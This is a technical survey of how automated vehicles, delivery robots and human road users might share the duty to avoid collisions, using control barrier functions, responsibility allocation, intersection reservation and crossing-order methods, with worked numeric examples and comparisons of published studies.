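If only mass is considered, a delivery robot is in the same position as a cyclist, because either one undergoes almost all of the change in speed when a car hits it. Song and Zhang conclude that a collision between a car and a robot calls for a stricter safety standard than one between two vehicles. A practical argument for going further and ranking robots with vulnerable road users is that a car's sensors may not distinguish a robot from a crouching person or a wheelchair user in time. A single rule for everything small and slow would remove the need to tell them apart. If there is a 5% chance that the object is a person, hitting it at 50 km/h carries an almost 3% risk of serious injury.

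But that argument supports caution about unidentified objects, and it no longer applies once the car has recognized a robot. A wrecked robot is property that its owner can replace. If a car had to hit either a robot or a cyclist, a planner that ranked them equally would have no basis for choosing the robot.

Protecting a robot can also injure people. In the Tallinn accident, a bus driver braked for a robot but hit it anyway, and the braking injured passengers, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. If a 12-tonne bus and a 50 kg robot collided at a closing speed of 30 km/h, the impact itself would change the bus's speed by about 0.1 km/h. The same braking might well have been worth the risk to passengers if a pedestrian had been in the robot's place.

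People behind the braking vehicle are also at risk, some more than others. Lubbe and colleagues cite American research in which car occupants' risk of serious injury reached 1% at a travel speed of 17 km/h in head-on crashes, but only at 91 km/h in rear-end crashes. A motorcyclist following the same vehicle has no car body or seat belt for protection.

A car that gave people absolute priority over property would never brake for a robot, because any braking carries some small risk to people. A more workable rule would be to brake fully for a person, but to brake for a recognized robot only as hard as passengers and following traffic can safely tolerate.

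Ranking robots with vulnerable road users fails most clearly when a robot collides with one of them. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured her, and a planned lawsuit by a man who says a robot hit him while he was cycling. These are allegations, but the danger is physically plausible. If a cyclist riding at 20 km/h hits a stationary 50 kg robot, the formula gives a sudden loss of about 7 km/h, and the fall can do more damage than the impact. The cyclist is therefore the one likely to be hurt, even though the robot would be vulnerable in a collision with a car.

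## Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

When two agents are on course to collide, a planner needs a rule for how much of the avoiding each one does. ORCA gives each agent half. Later methods let the fraction vary, and many use control barrier functions, which can work with accelerations as well as velocities and so suit agents that cannot change speed instantly.

### Control barrier functions

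A control barrier function, h, measures how much safety remains. It is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. The function may fall, but only at a limited rate:

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. While h is large, the agent may approach danger quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of decrease, which reaches zero when h does. An agent that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, provided it always has some control that satisfies the condition.

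Suppose a car is driving toward a stopped robot, and h is the gap between them in meters, less a safety margin. The condition then limits the car's speed to γh. If γ is 1 per second, the car may travel at 10 m/s when the gap is 10 m and at 5 m/s when it is 5 m. The constant γ has to suit the agent's brakes. With γ at 1, a car at 50 km/h that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² reaches the limit at a gap of 13.9 m, where it would have to brake at 13.9 m/s². If γ is 0.57, the car starts braking at 24 m, about twice its shortest stopping distance, and never needs more than 8 m/s².

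In practice the condition works as a safety filter. A planner or a trained policy proposes an action, and the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition:

minimize ‖u − u_intended‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −γh.

If the planned action satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it. If the planned action is to accelerate at 1 m/s² but the condition requires braking of at least 5 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at exactly 5 m/s². Aaron Ames and colleagues set out this approach in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). Before then, engineers could use barrier functions to verify that a system would stay safe, but not to design a controller that kept it safe.

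### Splitting one condition between two agents

For two moving agents, A and B, a natural choice is h = ‖p‖² − R², where p is the position of A minus that of B and R is the smallest permitted distance. But drivers and robots control their accelerations, and ḣ depends only on positions and velocities. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, solve this by applying the limit twice. They define ψ = ḣ + λ₁h and require that ψ̇ ≥ −λ₂ψ, which gives

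ḧ + (λ₁ + λ₂)ḣ + λ₁λ₂h ≥ 0.

The second derivative, ḧ, does contain the accelerations. Let a_A and a_B be the two accelerations and n the direction from B to A. Dividing the condition by twice the distance between the agents and rearranging it gives

n · a_A − n · a_B ≥ D.

The left side is the separating acceleration, or how hard the two agents are together pushing apart. D is the amount they need, which depends only on their current positions and velocities. (A turning robot adds a further term, left out here.) The condition can now be split in two:

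n · a_A ≥ αD and −n · a_B ≥ (1 − α)D.

The fractions α and 1 − α are the responsibility shares. Each new condition contains only one agent's acceleration, so each agent can satisfy its own without knowing what the other will do. The two conditions sum to the original one for any value of α, so the designer has to choose the shares on grounds other than collision avoidance.

The chosen split must still be physically possible. Suppose a car and a delivery robot need 6 m/s² of separating acceleration. An equal split would require 3 m/s² from each, but the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², so the car must provide at least five sixths of the total. The car can brake at 8 m/s², so it could also do all the avoiding.

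One sixth is a generous limit, because only acceleration along the line between the two agents counts. If the robot's corridor lies at 45 degrees to that line, the robot can contribute 0.7 m/s² and its share is at most 12%. If the car comes at the robot at right angles to the corridor, the robot can contribute nothing at that moment.

When the agents are far apart or moving away from each other, D is negative, and the shares divide the remaining freedom to approach, so a larger share means more freedom instead of more work. *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2023) uses shares in this sense. It gives the smaller share to the agent that faces the greater risk of collision from everyone around it, so that this agent moves more cautiously. In the paper's simulation, six agents swapped places 4.7% faster than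 with equal shares, because the two caught in the middle stopped and let the others go around. The same rule would restrict a pedestrian surrounded by cars more than it restricted the cars. The paper's measure of risk covers the likelihood of a collision but not the injury it would cause.

### Shares based on capability

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, divide the required acceleration between agents in proportion to each one's maximum acceleration. The car in the example would supply eight ninths of the 6 m/s², or 5.3, and the robot 0.7. If both agents can use their full acceleration along the line between them, neither share exceeds what that agent can supply unless the total required exceeds what they can supply together.

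Wang and colleagues tested the rule with three small robots that could accelerate at 2 m/s² and a large one limited to 0.5 m/s², so each small robot had 80% of the duty to avoid a collision with the large one. When all four crossed the same area, the small robots turned aside and the large one, which could not brake fast enough, kept going. This outcome is sensible among laboratory robots, but on a street the same rule could give cyclists most of the duty to avoid a truck.

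A robot can also use this rule without knowing its neighbors' acceleration limits. It starts with a low estimate of each limit and raises it if the neighbor accelerates harder than estimated. Wang and colleagues proved that the safety guarantee still holds when the estimates are too low.

Other methods assign the whole duty to one agent. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) uses an auction in which each agent bids the square of the change it would have to make to its intended acceleration. The lower bidder does all the avoiding, and an agent that cannot make the change bids infinity. If the car and the robot both intend to hold their speed, the car bids 36 and the robot infinity, so the car supplies all 6 m/s². *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*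 (2026) describes a similar all-or-nothing assignment, made by an optimizer using yes-or-no variables.

Assigning each conflict to one agent gives every agent fewer conditions to satisfy at once, which helps in a crowd. But an auction requires agents to send bids, which pedestrians cannot do. Autenrieb and Spiller also note that their bids measure effort well only when the agents are similar. The same 1 m/s² change takes a different amount of effort for a loaded truck than for a cyclist.

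Kim and colleagues' method covers robots that differ in how they can move as well as in how strongly. It has five types:

- a robot that can accelerate in any direction;
- a robot that drives and turns independently;
- a robot with two separately driven wheels, which can turn less sharply the faster it drives;
- a car-like robot;
- a car-like robot that cannot reverse.

To use one condition for all of them, Kim and colleagues control a point 10 or 20 cm ahead of each wheeled robot. Turning the robot moves this point sideways, so the point can move in any direction even though the robot cannot. This requires the robots to keep a little farther apart.

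At each step, the method calculates the greatest separating acceleration that each robot of a pair can produce, given its heading, speed and limits. Call these capabilities ρ_A and ρ_B. Robot A's share then has to satisfy

1 − ρ_B/D ≤ α ≤ ρ_A/D,

and also lie between 0 and 1. The upper limit is the most that A can do, and the lower limit is what B would leave undone. Within this range, the method favors giving more of the duty to the robot that can accelerate more strongly back to its intended motion afterward. If the car and the delivery robot had both fallen equally far below their intended speeds, this would give the car four fifths, because it accelerates at up to 4 m/s² and the robot at up to 1. Four fifths is below the feasible range, so the method would raise the car's share to five sixths. Kim and colleagues call this last step clipping.

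In the simulations, groups of 10, 20 and 30 robots, with equal numbers of each type, crossed an 11-by-11-meter area to random goals. Each group size had 50 trials. A violation in the table means two robots came closer than their safety distance, which is not always a collision.

| | Robots arriving (10 / 20 / 30 robots) | Violations per trial (10 / 20 / 30 robots) |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' method | 97.4% / 94.7% / 89.6% | 0.1 / 1.2 / 5.1 |
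| Same motion model for every robot | 42.4% / 36.6% / 29.9% | 2.5 / 11.5 / 25.2 |
| Worst-case assumption about the others | 33.4% / 3.9% / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Same planner with no safety filter | 94.2% / 90.9% / 87.1% | 4.3 / 22.7 / 59.7 |

The same-model method treated every robot as if it could accelerate in any direction, and most robots failed to arrive. Under the worst-case assumption, each robot planned as if its neighbors would not cooperate. In larger groups, robots using this method often froze before reaching their goals, which is the main reason it had few violations.

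These comparisons do not show how much the shares contributed, because the methods also differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues tested that by changing only the shares. With 30 robots and equal shares, a robot had no control that satisfied all its conditions in 3.48% of time steps. Shares based on capability reduced this to 2.29%, and clipping reduced it to 1.92%. Most of the improvement came from the robots that could not reverse, whose rate fell from 13.47% to 6.62%. The rates for the three most maneuverable types barely changed. Kim and colleagues report this comparison only for these infeasible steps, so it does not directly show how many violations the shares prevented.

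The simulated robots were all of similar size and had the same speed limit, 1 m/s. Five physical robots, one of each type, behaved as expected at 0.3 m/s, with the more maneuverable ones making wider detours. The safety function contains only distances and doesn't account for harm, so a robot would have had the same share of the duty to avoid a collision whether it was about to hit another robot or a child.

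### Shares learned from human drivers

A designer can estimate the shares from how people drive instead of choosing them. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on recordings of traffic in Boston. The network learned shares under which the drivers' recorded actions mostly satisfied their safety conditions. It assigned more responsibility to a following car than to the car in front, and more to a car stopped at an intersection than to one already crossing. The data contained only vehicles.

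In 120 simulated scenarios, the learned shares led to a safety violation rate of 0.83%, against 2.5% for an even split. If these are percentages of the scenarios, they represent one violation and three, too few to support a firm conclusion. The worst-case assumption also gave 0.83%, but the car covered about 6% less distance. The learned shares matched human driving no better than an even split did. In data held back from training, drivers broke the learned condition 9.5% of the time and the even-split condition 8.1%.

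Learning shares this way is difficult because a recording does not reveal what a driver wanted. As Cosner and colleagues point out, a driver who slows down may have wanted to or may have had to. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, make this question central by defining responsibility as a willingness to depart from one's intended action. In their model, two drivers jointly choose the accelerations that minimize

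w_A‖a_A − a_A,intended‖² + w_B‖a_B − a_B,intended‖²

while satisfying the shared safety condition. The weights add up to one, and a driver with a larger weight departs less from the intended action. If neither driver reaches a physical limit, A makes a fraction 1 − w_A of the correction, so this fraction is A's share.

Remy and colleagues fitted the weights to data from pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator, but had to write the intended actions by hand. When a faster car came from behind, the model learned that the slower car yields. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, some pairs resolved the conflict one way and some the other, and the model learned equal shares in every situation.

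To represent such mixed behavior, *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) estimates a probability for each possible set of weights. The researchers used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection, which gave 30,000 data points. Nobody can observe the true weights, so they tested how well the model predicted the cars' paths over the next second. Its average error was 18 to 22 cm, depending on the version. Assuming that every driver carried out the intended action gave an error of 41 cm, while a network that predicted the accelerations directly had an error of 14 cm. Most cars in the recordings held a constant speed, which led two versions of the model to give everyone the same weight all the time. The paper leaves pedestrians and bicycles to future work.

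These models help predict what drivers will do, but they do not determine what an automated vehicle should do. If slower cars usually yield to faster ones, an automated vehicle that copied the pattern would take priority when it was the faster one, and so would do less to avoid a collision in the encounters where a collision would be worst. Defining responsibility as departure from the intended action adds to the problem. A pedestrian who jumps back from a truck has departed a long way from the intended action, while the truck driver who kept going has not departed at all. A model fitted to enough encounters of this kind would learn to treat pedestrians as the responsible party, when in fact they yield because they would be the ones hurt.

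Still, a vehicle that departs from local habits may surprise people. That is a reason to know the habits and allow for them, but not to copy every one.

### Capability against harm

The main argument for allocating the duty by capability is that it goes to the agent that can carry it out, since a duty that an agent cannot fulfill protects nobody. But capability is partly a choice, so if an operator ran trucks with weaker brakes, those trucks would get a smaller share of the duty and cyclists would have to do more.

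Allocation by harm gives the larger share of the duty to the agent that would do the greater harm. *The Highway Code*, the official rules for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, applies this principle in its hierarchy of road users. Under Rule H1, people in charge of the vehicles that can do the most harm "bear the greatest responsibility to take care". The rule applies most strongly to drivers of motor vehicles, starting with large goods vehicles. Cyclists have a similar responsibility toward pedestrians, and everyone, including pedestrians, must still look out for their own and others' safety.

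Breaking Rule H1 is not an offense in itself, but a court can use the breach as evidence when deciding who is liable. The "responsibility" in the rule covers the whole approach to a crossing, not just a share of the avoiding motion, so a truck driver can meet it by slowing down early as well as by braking hard at the end.

The two principles conflict when a loaded truck meets an agile cyclist. Islam and colleagues' truck weighs 15,000 kg and brakes at 4 m/s². Assume the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg and can brake at 5 m/s². The truck is travelling at 30 km/h and the cyclist at 15 km/h. They are 13 m apart and heading straight toward each other, perhaps because one is turning across the other's path. They need a separating acceleration of 6 m/s², which is the square of their closing speed divided by twice the gap. The table shows what happens if each brakes only as hard as its share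 requires, until the truck has to brake fully.

| Rule | Truck brakes at | Cyclist brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | Truck hits the stopped cyclist at 9 km/h |
| In proportion to braking limits | 2.7 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | Truck hits the stopped cyclist at 10 km/h |
| In proportion to mass | 4.0 m/s² (6.0 required) | Almost 0 | They collide at a closing speed of 26 km/h |
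| As much as possible to the truck | 4.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | Both stop just in time |

Allocation by capability fails because the cyclist stops after 1.25 seconds and cannot ride backward. The truck is then 2 m away and still traveling at 18 km/h, so even full braking is too late. A braking limit is an incomplete measure of capability because an agent can brake only while it is moving.

Allocation by harm, using mass as a rough measure, does even worse here. It would require the truck to brake at 6 m/s², which is more than it can manage, and require almost no braking from the cyclist. A real cyclist would brake hard whatever the rule, and if both braked fully, they would stop with more than 2 m to spare. But an automated truck designed around either rule would be relying on the cyclist to brake hard.

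### Combining capability and harm

The last row of the table combines the two principles. Capability sets the range of feasible shares, and harm determines which share within that range to use. When 6 m/s² is needed, the truck's share can be from one sixth to two thirds. Under the harm principle, the truck takes the highest feasible share, two thirds.

Kim and colleagues' method could accommodate this with one change. A's preliminary share, now based on how well each robot can resume its intended motion, would instead be the harm A would do to B divided by the total harm they would do to each other. The method would then clip this share to the feasible range. The safety guarantee would still hold under the same conditions, because it holds for any two shares that add up to one. None of the studies described here has tested this combination.

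The response should also depend on potential harm when no split can avoid the collision. In that case, Kim and colleagues' method assigns equal shares. If the car and the delivery robot needed a combined 9.5 m/s², 0.5 m/s² more than they can produce, the car's share would be 4.75 m/s², and the filter could leave it braking at little more than half its maximum. This hardly matters at the low speeds of the simulation. But if the other party were a pedestrian, every meter of hard braking would reduce the risk of serious injury, so the car should brake fully.

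A vehicle also has to estimate what a person can do. A child or an older cyclist may react late or brake weakly, and people do not run safety filters, so the vehicle can expect them to do their assigned share but cannot guarantee it. Underestimating their capability raises the vehicle's minimum share, which is safer than overestimating it as long as the fallback is full braking.

The truck has the most influence over the outcome before the conflict begins, because the required separating acceleration rises with the square of the closing speed. In the next table, the gap stays at 13 m and the cyclist's speed at 15 km/h, and only the truck's speed varies.

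| Truck's speed | Separating acceleration needed | Largest share the truck can take | Braking the cyclist needs if the truck brakes fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.0 m/s² | 67% | 2.0 m/s² |
| 25 km/h | 4.7 m/s² | 84% | 1.2 m/s² |
| 20 km/h | 3.6 m/s² | 100% | 0.9 m/s² |

At about 22 km/h or less, the truck could take on the whole duty to avoid a collision, though the cyclist would still have to brake gently to avoid riding into the stopped truck. This is similar to the Highway Code, which expects everyone to take some care. The lower speed also makes any collision less severe.

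A planner could therefore choose an approach speed that lets the more dangerous agent take on as much of the avoidance as its brakes allow. This is close to the worst-case assumption that made Kim and colleagues' robots freeze, and a truck that applied it to every agent nearby might make little progress at a busy crossing. The truck would make more progress if it applied the assumption only to people without a vehicle's protection and shared the duty with other vehicles according to capability.

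## Deciding who crosses first

Responsibility shares apply to two agents that are already on course to collide. If agents settle beforehand who crosses first, most of those conflicts never arise, and the agent that goes second only has to wait.

Finding a good order is difficult because there are so many. Vehicles in one lane cannot overtake each other, so a controller can choose only how to interleave the queues. With n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ vehicles on the four arms of a crossing, the number of possible orders is

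(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)! / (n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄!).

At a four-way intersection, one vehicle on each arm allows 24 crossing orders, two allow 2,520, three allow 369,600 and four allow more than 63 million. Suriyarachchi and colleagues use the formula behind these counts to explain why a controller cannot try every order. Many orders are equivalent, because two vehicles whose paths never meet can go in either order, but far too many remain to check several times a second.

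Every practical method therefore takes a shortcut, and each shortcut favors somebody.

### Reserving space and time

In one of the best-known systems, by Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, vehicles book space in the intersection before they enter it. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (Gregoire, 2014) explains that an approaching vehicle asks a central manager for part of the intersection during a certain interval and commits to a starting time and a speed profile. The manager accepts the request only if it is compatible with existing bookings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Cooperative Intersection Management for Heterogeneous Connected Vehicles* (Gholamhosseinian and Seitz, 2022) describes the common version, in which the intersection is a grid of cells and a vehicle books each cell on its path for the time it will be there.

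Reservation works well for vehicles with different dynamics because each booking can be as long as the vehicle needs. Starting from rest, the car modeled by Islam and colleagues would have to book a 3.5 m lane for 2.6 seconds, their semi-trailer would need 6.3 seconds, and Song and Zhang's delivery robot would need 3.2 seconds. But a booking requires the vehicle to move exactly as planned. A robot that pauses halfway for a pedestrian is still in the lane when its booking ends, and the manager may have assigned the lane to a car.

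Most centralized reservation systems accept requests on a first-come, first-served basis. Gholamhosseinian and Seitz consider this fair but note that it performs much worse as traffic gets denser. An optimized order lets more vehicles through but takes longer to compute, which requires larger safety margins around the vehicles.

The fairness of first come, first served to unlike agents depends on how arriving first is defined. In *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, Mertens and Buchholz (2025) use a version that ranks vehicles by their distance from the intersection divided by their speed, with a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s. They apply it only to vehicles. If it also covered robots and pedestrians, a delivery robot 10 m away at 5 km/h would be 7.2 seconds from the crossing and would lose its turn to a car 90 m away at 50 km/h. A pedestrian standing 1 m from the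 road would count as 10 seconds away and would have to wait for a car 130 m away at the same speed.

Ranking agents by when they enter a control zone has the opposite bias. In a 150 m zone, the robot would take its place in the order 108 seconds before reaching the crossing, and a car only 11 seconds before.

### Fixing only the order

A plan that specifies less can be more robust to unexpected events. In *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints*, Gregoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle (2013) fix only which agent of each conflicting pair goes first, and leave speeds and times open. Each agent follows a set path and never reverses. The priorities must not form a loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. Without a loop, there is always a solution, because in the worst case the agents can cross one at a time.

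At each time step, an agent that has to yield checks the worst case, in which it accelerates for one step and then brakes fully while every agent with priority over it brakes fully from the start. If this would cause no collision and keep the agreed order, the agent may accelerate. Otherwise it brakes. Gregoire and colleagues proved that agents that start in a safe state and follow this rule never collide and all eventually cross.

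The rule accounts for each agent's brakes and size. Suppose a delivery robot has priority, a time step lasts 100 milliseconds and a car approaches at 50 km/h. The car can hold its speed until it is 13.4 m from the robot's corridor. Islam and colleagues' truck, whose brakes are half as strong, would have to start braking at 25.5 m. If the car had priority, the robot could continue until it was 1.1 m from the lane. An agent may always brake earlier and more gently than the rule requires.

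In this scheme, an agent with priority has a responsibility share of zero, since the yielding agent does all the avoiding. Gregoire and colleagues take the priorities as given, but their guarantee suggests how to assign them on a street. It holds even if an agent brakes without warning, for any length of time, but not if an agent that should wait goes anyway. The guarantee therefore covers a pedestrian who hesitates in the road if pedestrians have priority, but fails if cars have priority and a pedestrian steps out early. This is a reason to give priority to the agents that nobody can command, apart from how badly a collision would hurt them.

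A car can go second only if it still has room to stop, so the decision has to come early. The guarantee also assumes set paths, which pedestrians do not follow. A car would need to treat the full width of road a person might walk on as the conflict area.

### Bidding for a turn

The central controller in *GAMEOPT+* sets the order by auction and then computes speeds that fit it. Besides their position, speed and direction, vehicles in a 150 m zone on each arm report their lane, waiting time, length, limits on acceleration and braking, class, and a driver preference between speed and saving fuel. Each vehicle's bid is

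ω₁(c₁ − τ) + ω₂(c₂ − s) + ω₃w + ω₄A.

Here s is the distance to the intersection, τ the time to reach it at the current speed, w the time spent in the zone and A a score for assertiveness. The constants c₁ and c₂ are upper limits on the time and distance, and the ω weights set how much each term counts. The highest bidder goes first. If a high bidder is stuck behind a low bidder, it passes part of its bid to the low bidder.

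The vehicle's class sets the range of A. In Suriyarachchi and colleagues' example, emergency vehicles score 7 to 10 and passenger cars 1 to 5. The first two terms favor vehicles that are close and fast, while waiting time gradually offsets the disadvantage of those that are distant and slow.

By changing the weights, the controller generates several candidate orders. For each order it chooses target speeds u that minimize the sum, over all vehicles, of

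λPˢ(u − v_max)² + (1 − λ)Pᵛ(u − v)²,

where v is the current speed and v_max the speed limit. Pˢ is large for vehicles that want to go fast, and Pᵛ is large for those that want to keep a steady speed. With λ at 0.7, as in the simulations, a vehicle traveling at 10 m/s under a 20 m/s limit gets a target of 17 m/s if its two priorities are equal. If a truck's Pᵛ were five times its Pˢ, its target would be 13.2 m/s. Acceleration limits and the need to avoid other vehicles then restrict these targets.

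A vehicle must also clear the crossing before a conflicting one arrives. The controller allows (length + 25 m)/u for this, which at u = 10 m/s is 3 seconds for a 5 m car and just over 4 seconds for a 16.5 m semi-trailer. Length, acceleration and braking therefore affect the result. The controller keeps the order with the lowest cost and repeats the process every 100 milliseconds.

In simulation, *GAMEOPT+* let through about 25% more vehicles than traffic lights did and 137% more than crossing in order of arrival, which stood in for a stop sign. Compared with traffic lights, it reduced the average time in the zone by about 70% and fuel use by 50%. Time in the zone fell by 75% for emergency vehicles, and fuel use fell by 54% for trucks, so the special treatment of these classes added only four or five percentage points to the reductions for traffic as a whole.

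These results depend on flawless communication and on every vehicle obeying, and Suriyarachchi and colleagues do not report collisions among their performance measures. Their crossing order favors urgency and fuel economy, and keeping trucks at a steady speed can make lighter vehicles slow down more. A designer could give cyclists a high range for A, but the current bid does not account for how badly a collision would hurt anyone.

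### Making some vehicles costlier to delay

A crossing order can also emerge without a controller that assigns turns. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats traffic as a game in which each vehicle minimizes its own penalty, which rises when the vehicle uses effort, departs from its target speed or comes close to others. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no vehicle can do better by changing only its own.

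Finding an equilibrium usually means solving each vehicle's problem repeatedly as the others change. A potential function avoids this because, when one vehicle alone changes its policy, the function changes by as much as that vehicle's cost. The policies that minimize the function are therefore an equilibrium. An exact potential function requires any two vehicles to affect each other equally, which a truck and a small car might not. Hu and colleagues allow an error, α, and show that it is at most proportional to the largest total imbalance between any one vehicle and the rest. Weighting each vehicle's cost suitably reduces the error, in some cases to zero.

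One test of the method used a crossing with eight vehicles, four on each road. The penalty for departing from the target speed was 30 times as high for vehicles on the major road as for those on the minor road. The major-road vehicles kept close to their target speed, while on the minor road the leading vehicles sped up to get clear and the following ones waited. The minor-road vehicles yielded because their penalty for delay was lower, not because a rule required it. With equal penalties, the leading vehicles on both roads went first.

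The same mechanism could protect cyclists if a designer set a high penalty for delaying them. In another test, on a stretch of road, Hu and colleagues instead made large vehicles influence others strongly and respond weakly. In the resulting equilibrium, large vehicles kept to the middle of the group while small ones moved to the edges. That may be realistic, but it makes the lightest vehicles do most of the avoiding.

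Strong asymmetry also weakens the method's guarantee of efficiency. If vehicles affect each other equally, their total cost at the selected equilibrium is at most twice what full cooperation could achieve. With the influence values from the test of large and small vehicles, the bound rises to nearly a thousand times. The actual loss may be small, since this is a worst case, but the bound is too loose to guarantee that.

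The vehicles learn to coordinate with one another during training. Each trained policy then uses only the time and the vehicle's own state, so it cannot respond to a pedestrian who appears unexpectedly.

### Working around drivers who do not cooperate

Mertens and Buchholz's planner needs only some vehicles to cooperate. Roadside sensors track all vehicles in an area about 100 m across, and a nearby computer revises the crossing order five times a second. The planner can change the order of two vehicles only if both are cooperating. It has no information about which way human drivers will turn, so it plans for each to take the route that conflicts most with everyone else's.

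The planner starts from the current order and considers up to 100 variations, for example by adding, removing or reversing one priority. For each, it predicts the traffic over the next 12 seconds and rejects any order that leads to a collision. From the rest, it chooses the order that loses the least time compared with driving at the speed limit. A new order must save at least a second for each pair it reverses, which keeps the plan from changing constantly. Each cooperating vehicle then receives an earliest time to enter the conflict zone or a latest time to leave it. The vehicle's own software plans the movement and can refuse the request.

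The planner gives more weight to a vehicle's lost time the longer the vehicle has been nearly stationary. The weight is 1 + t/10, where t is the number of seconds since the vehicle last exceeded 10 km/h, so after 30 seconds its lost time counts four times as much as that of a vehicle that has just arrived. This prevents the planner from holding up one vehicle forever for the benefit of the rest.

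Mertens and Buchholz simulated 316 traffic situations at 13 real places, including intersections and roundabouts. The table shows how much average waiting time fell compared with the same traffic without cooperation.

| | 40% of vehicles cooperate | All vehicles cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles only learn whose paths do not conflict with theirs | 7% | 23% |
| First in, first out | 11% | 53% |
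| Full planner | 13% | 65% |

With 40% of vehicles cooperating, more than half of the gain came from telling vehicles when they had no reason to wait. The planner also reduced the share of conflicts in which one vehicle entered the zone less than a second after another had left, from 0.2% to 0.1% with 40% cooperating and from 0.3% to 0.0% with all of them. This is weak evidence of safety, because the simulated human drivers also followed a model designed to avoid collisions, and real drivers are harder to predict. On recorded traffic, the planner correctly predicted the crossing order in 84% of scenes at intersections and 78% at roundabouts.

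Of these methods, Mertens and Buchholz's would be the easiest to extend to pedestrians, because its planner observes road users who do not cooperate and plans around them. Their paper leaves cyclists and buses to future work.

### Why rare vehicles gained most

In Islam and colleagues' system, each robot vehicle decides for itself whether to stop or go, and no planner compares crossing orders. If several on conflicting paths choose to go, priority depends on waiting time and queue length. Only passenger cars were automated, but trucks and vans also benefited. The next table gives the results when robot vehicles made up 90% of traffic.

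| Vehicle type | Share of traffic | Reduction in waiting time compared with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.3% | 87% |
| Pickup | 1% | 78% |
| Semi-trailer | 3.7% | 62% |
| Van | 5% | 62% |
| Passenger car | 90% | 52% |

Islam and colleagues call this a "rarity advantage". They suggest that rare vehicles add little to congestion but can use the gaps robot vehicles create.

The evidence for trucks is weak. The four simulated intersections handled about 1,100 vehicles combined in each 1,000-second run. Trucks were 0.3% of these, or about three per run, and ten runs would include about 33. Trucks also waited less than cars under ordinary traffic lights, 35 seconds against about 50, although the lights don't give trucks priority. Part of the difference may come from chance or from the routes these few trucks took. When robot vehicles made up 70% of traffic, trucks and pickups gained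 equally, even though pickups were three times as common.

The averages by vehicle type are also hard to reconcile with the paper's averages by intersection. The intersection averages come to about 16 seconds for all traffic, but cars, vans and semi-trailers, which made up nearly all of that traffic, averaged 20 seconds or more. The results still support the broader finding that every type waited less than at traffic lights once robot vehicles reached 40%.

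A rare cyclist or delivery robot probably would not get the same advantage. A truck in this simulation waits in a lane and adds to the queue that robot vehicles respond to, whereas someone standing at the curb does not add to that queue.

### Pedestrians and robots that cannot bid

The simulations in *GAMEOPT+* and those by Hu and colleagues, Mertens and Buchholz, and Islam and colleagues contain no pedestrians. If pedestrians were added without a way to claim a turn, they would have to wait for a gap, and efficient coordination leaves few gaps. Some *GAMEOPT+* tests had 5,200 vehicles an hour. If these were spread evenly over the four arms, about 2,600 an hour would pass any point on one arm, counting both directions. With random spacing, a delivery robot that needs 10.8 seconds to cross four lanes would find a long enough gap about once an hour, and a pedestrian who needs 10 seconds would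 find one about twice an hour.

Delivery robots could send requests if their makers and the controller used the same protocol. Pedestrians could carry a device that sends them, and Gholamhosseinian and Seitz include people on foot among the road users who can communicate this way. But a system that gives a turn only to people with a working device fails children who don't carry one and anyone whose battery is flat. Roadside sensors that detect people and make the request for them would be safer, with a longer booking for those who walk slowly. The controller would also have to keep the road clear until the person had left it, even if the booked time had run out.

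Agents can also settle the order through movement alone. A car that slows early signals that it will yield. *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference* (Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa, 2020) presents a planner based on this idea. The planner considers only the distinct ways in which the cars can cross, such as A passing before B or B before A, rather than every possible path. Each car uses the movements so far to estimate how likely each outcome is, then chooses an action that makes the outcome less uncertain. In simulations with two to four cars that exchanged no messages, the planner reduced collisions by at least 65% compared with planners that predicted individual paths.

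Those cars observed one another perfectly, and all of them wanted short, collision-free routes. People are harder to predict because they can stop or turn within a step. A car can still make its own intention clear by braking early, and a pedestrian who sees this gets the same information a message would have carried. The method does not favor any type of agent, so whichever agent first and most clearly shows that it intends to go is likely to get the turn.

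### Rules in place of computation

A general rule can set the order without communication. In an Australian shared zone, drivers must give way to every pedestrian, and the speed limit is often 10 km/h. At that speed, the standard car can brake to a stop in half a meter, and Islam and colleagues' truck can stop in about one meter. A human driver who takes a second to react travels another 2.8 meters before braking.

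The low speed limit makes it practical to give the driver the whole duty. This extends the principle behind the Highway Code's hierarchy of road users. Switzerland has a similar arrangement in its encounter zones, where pedestrians have the right of way.

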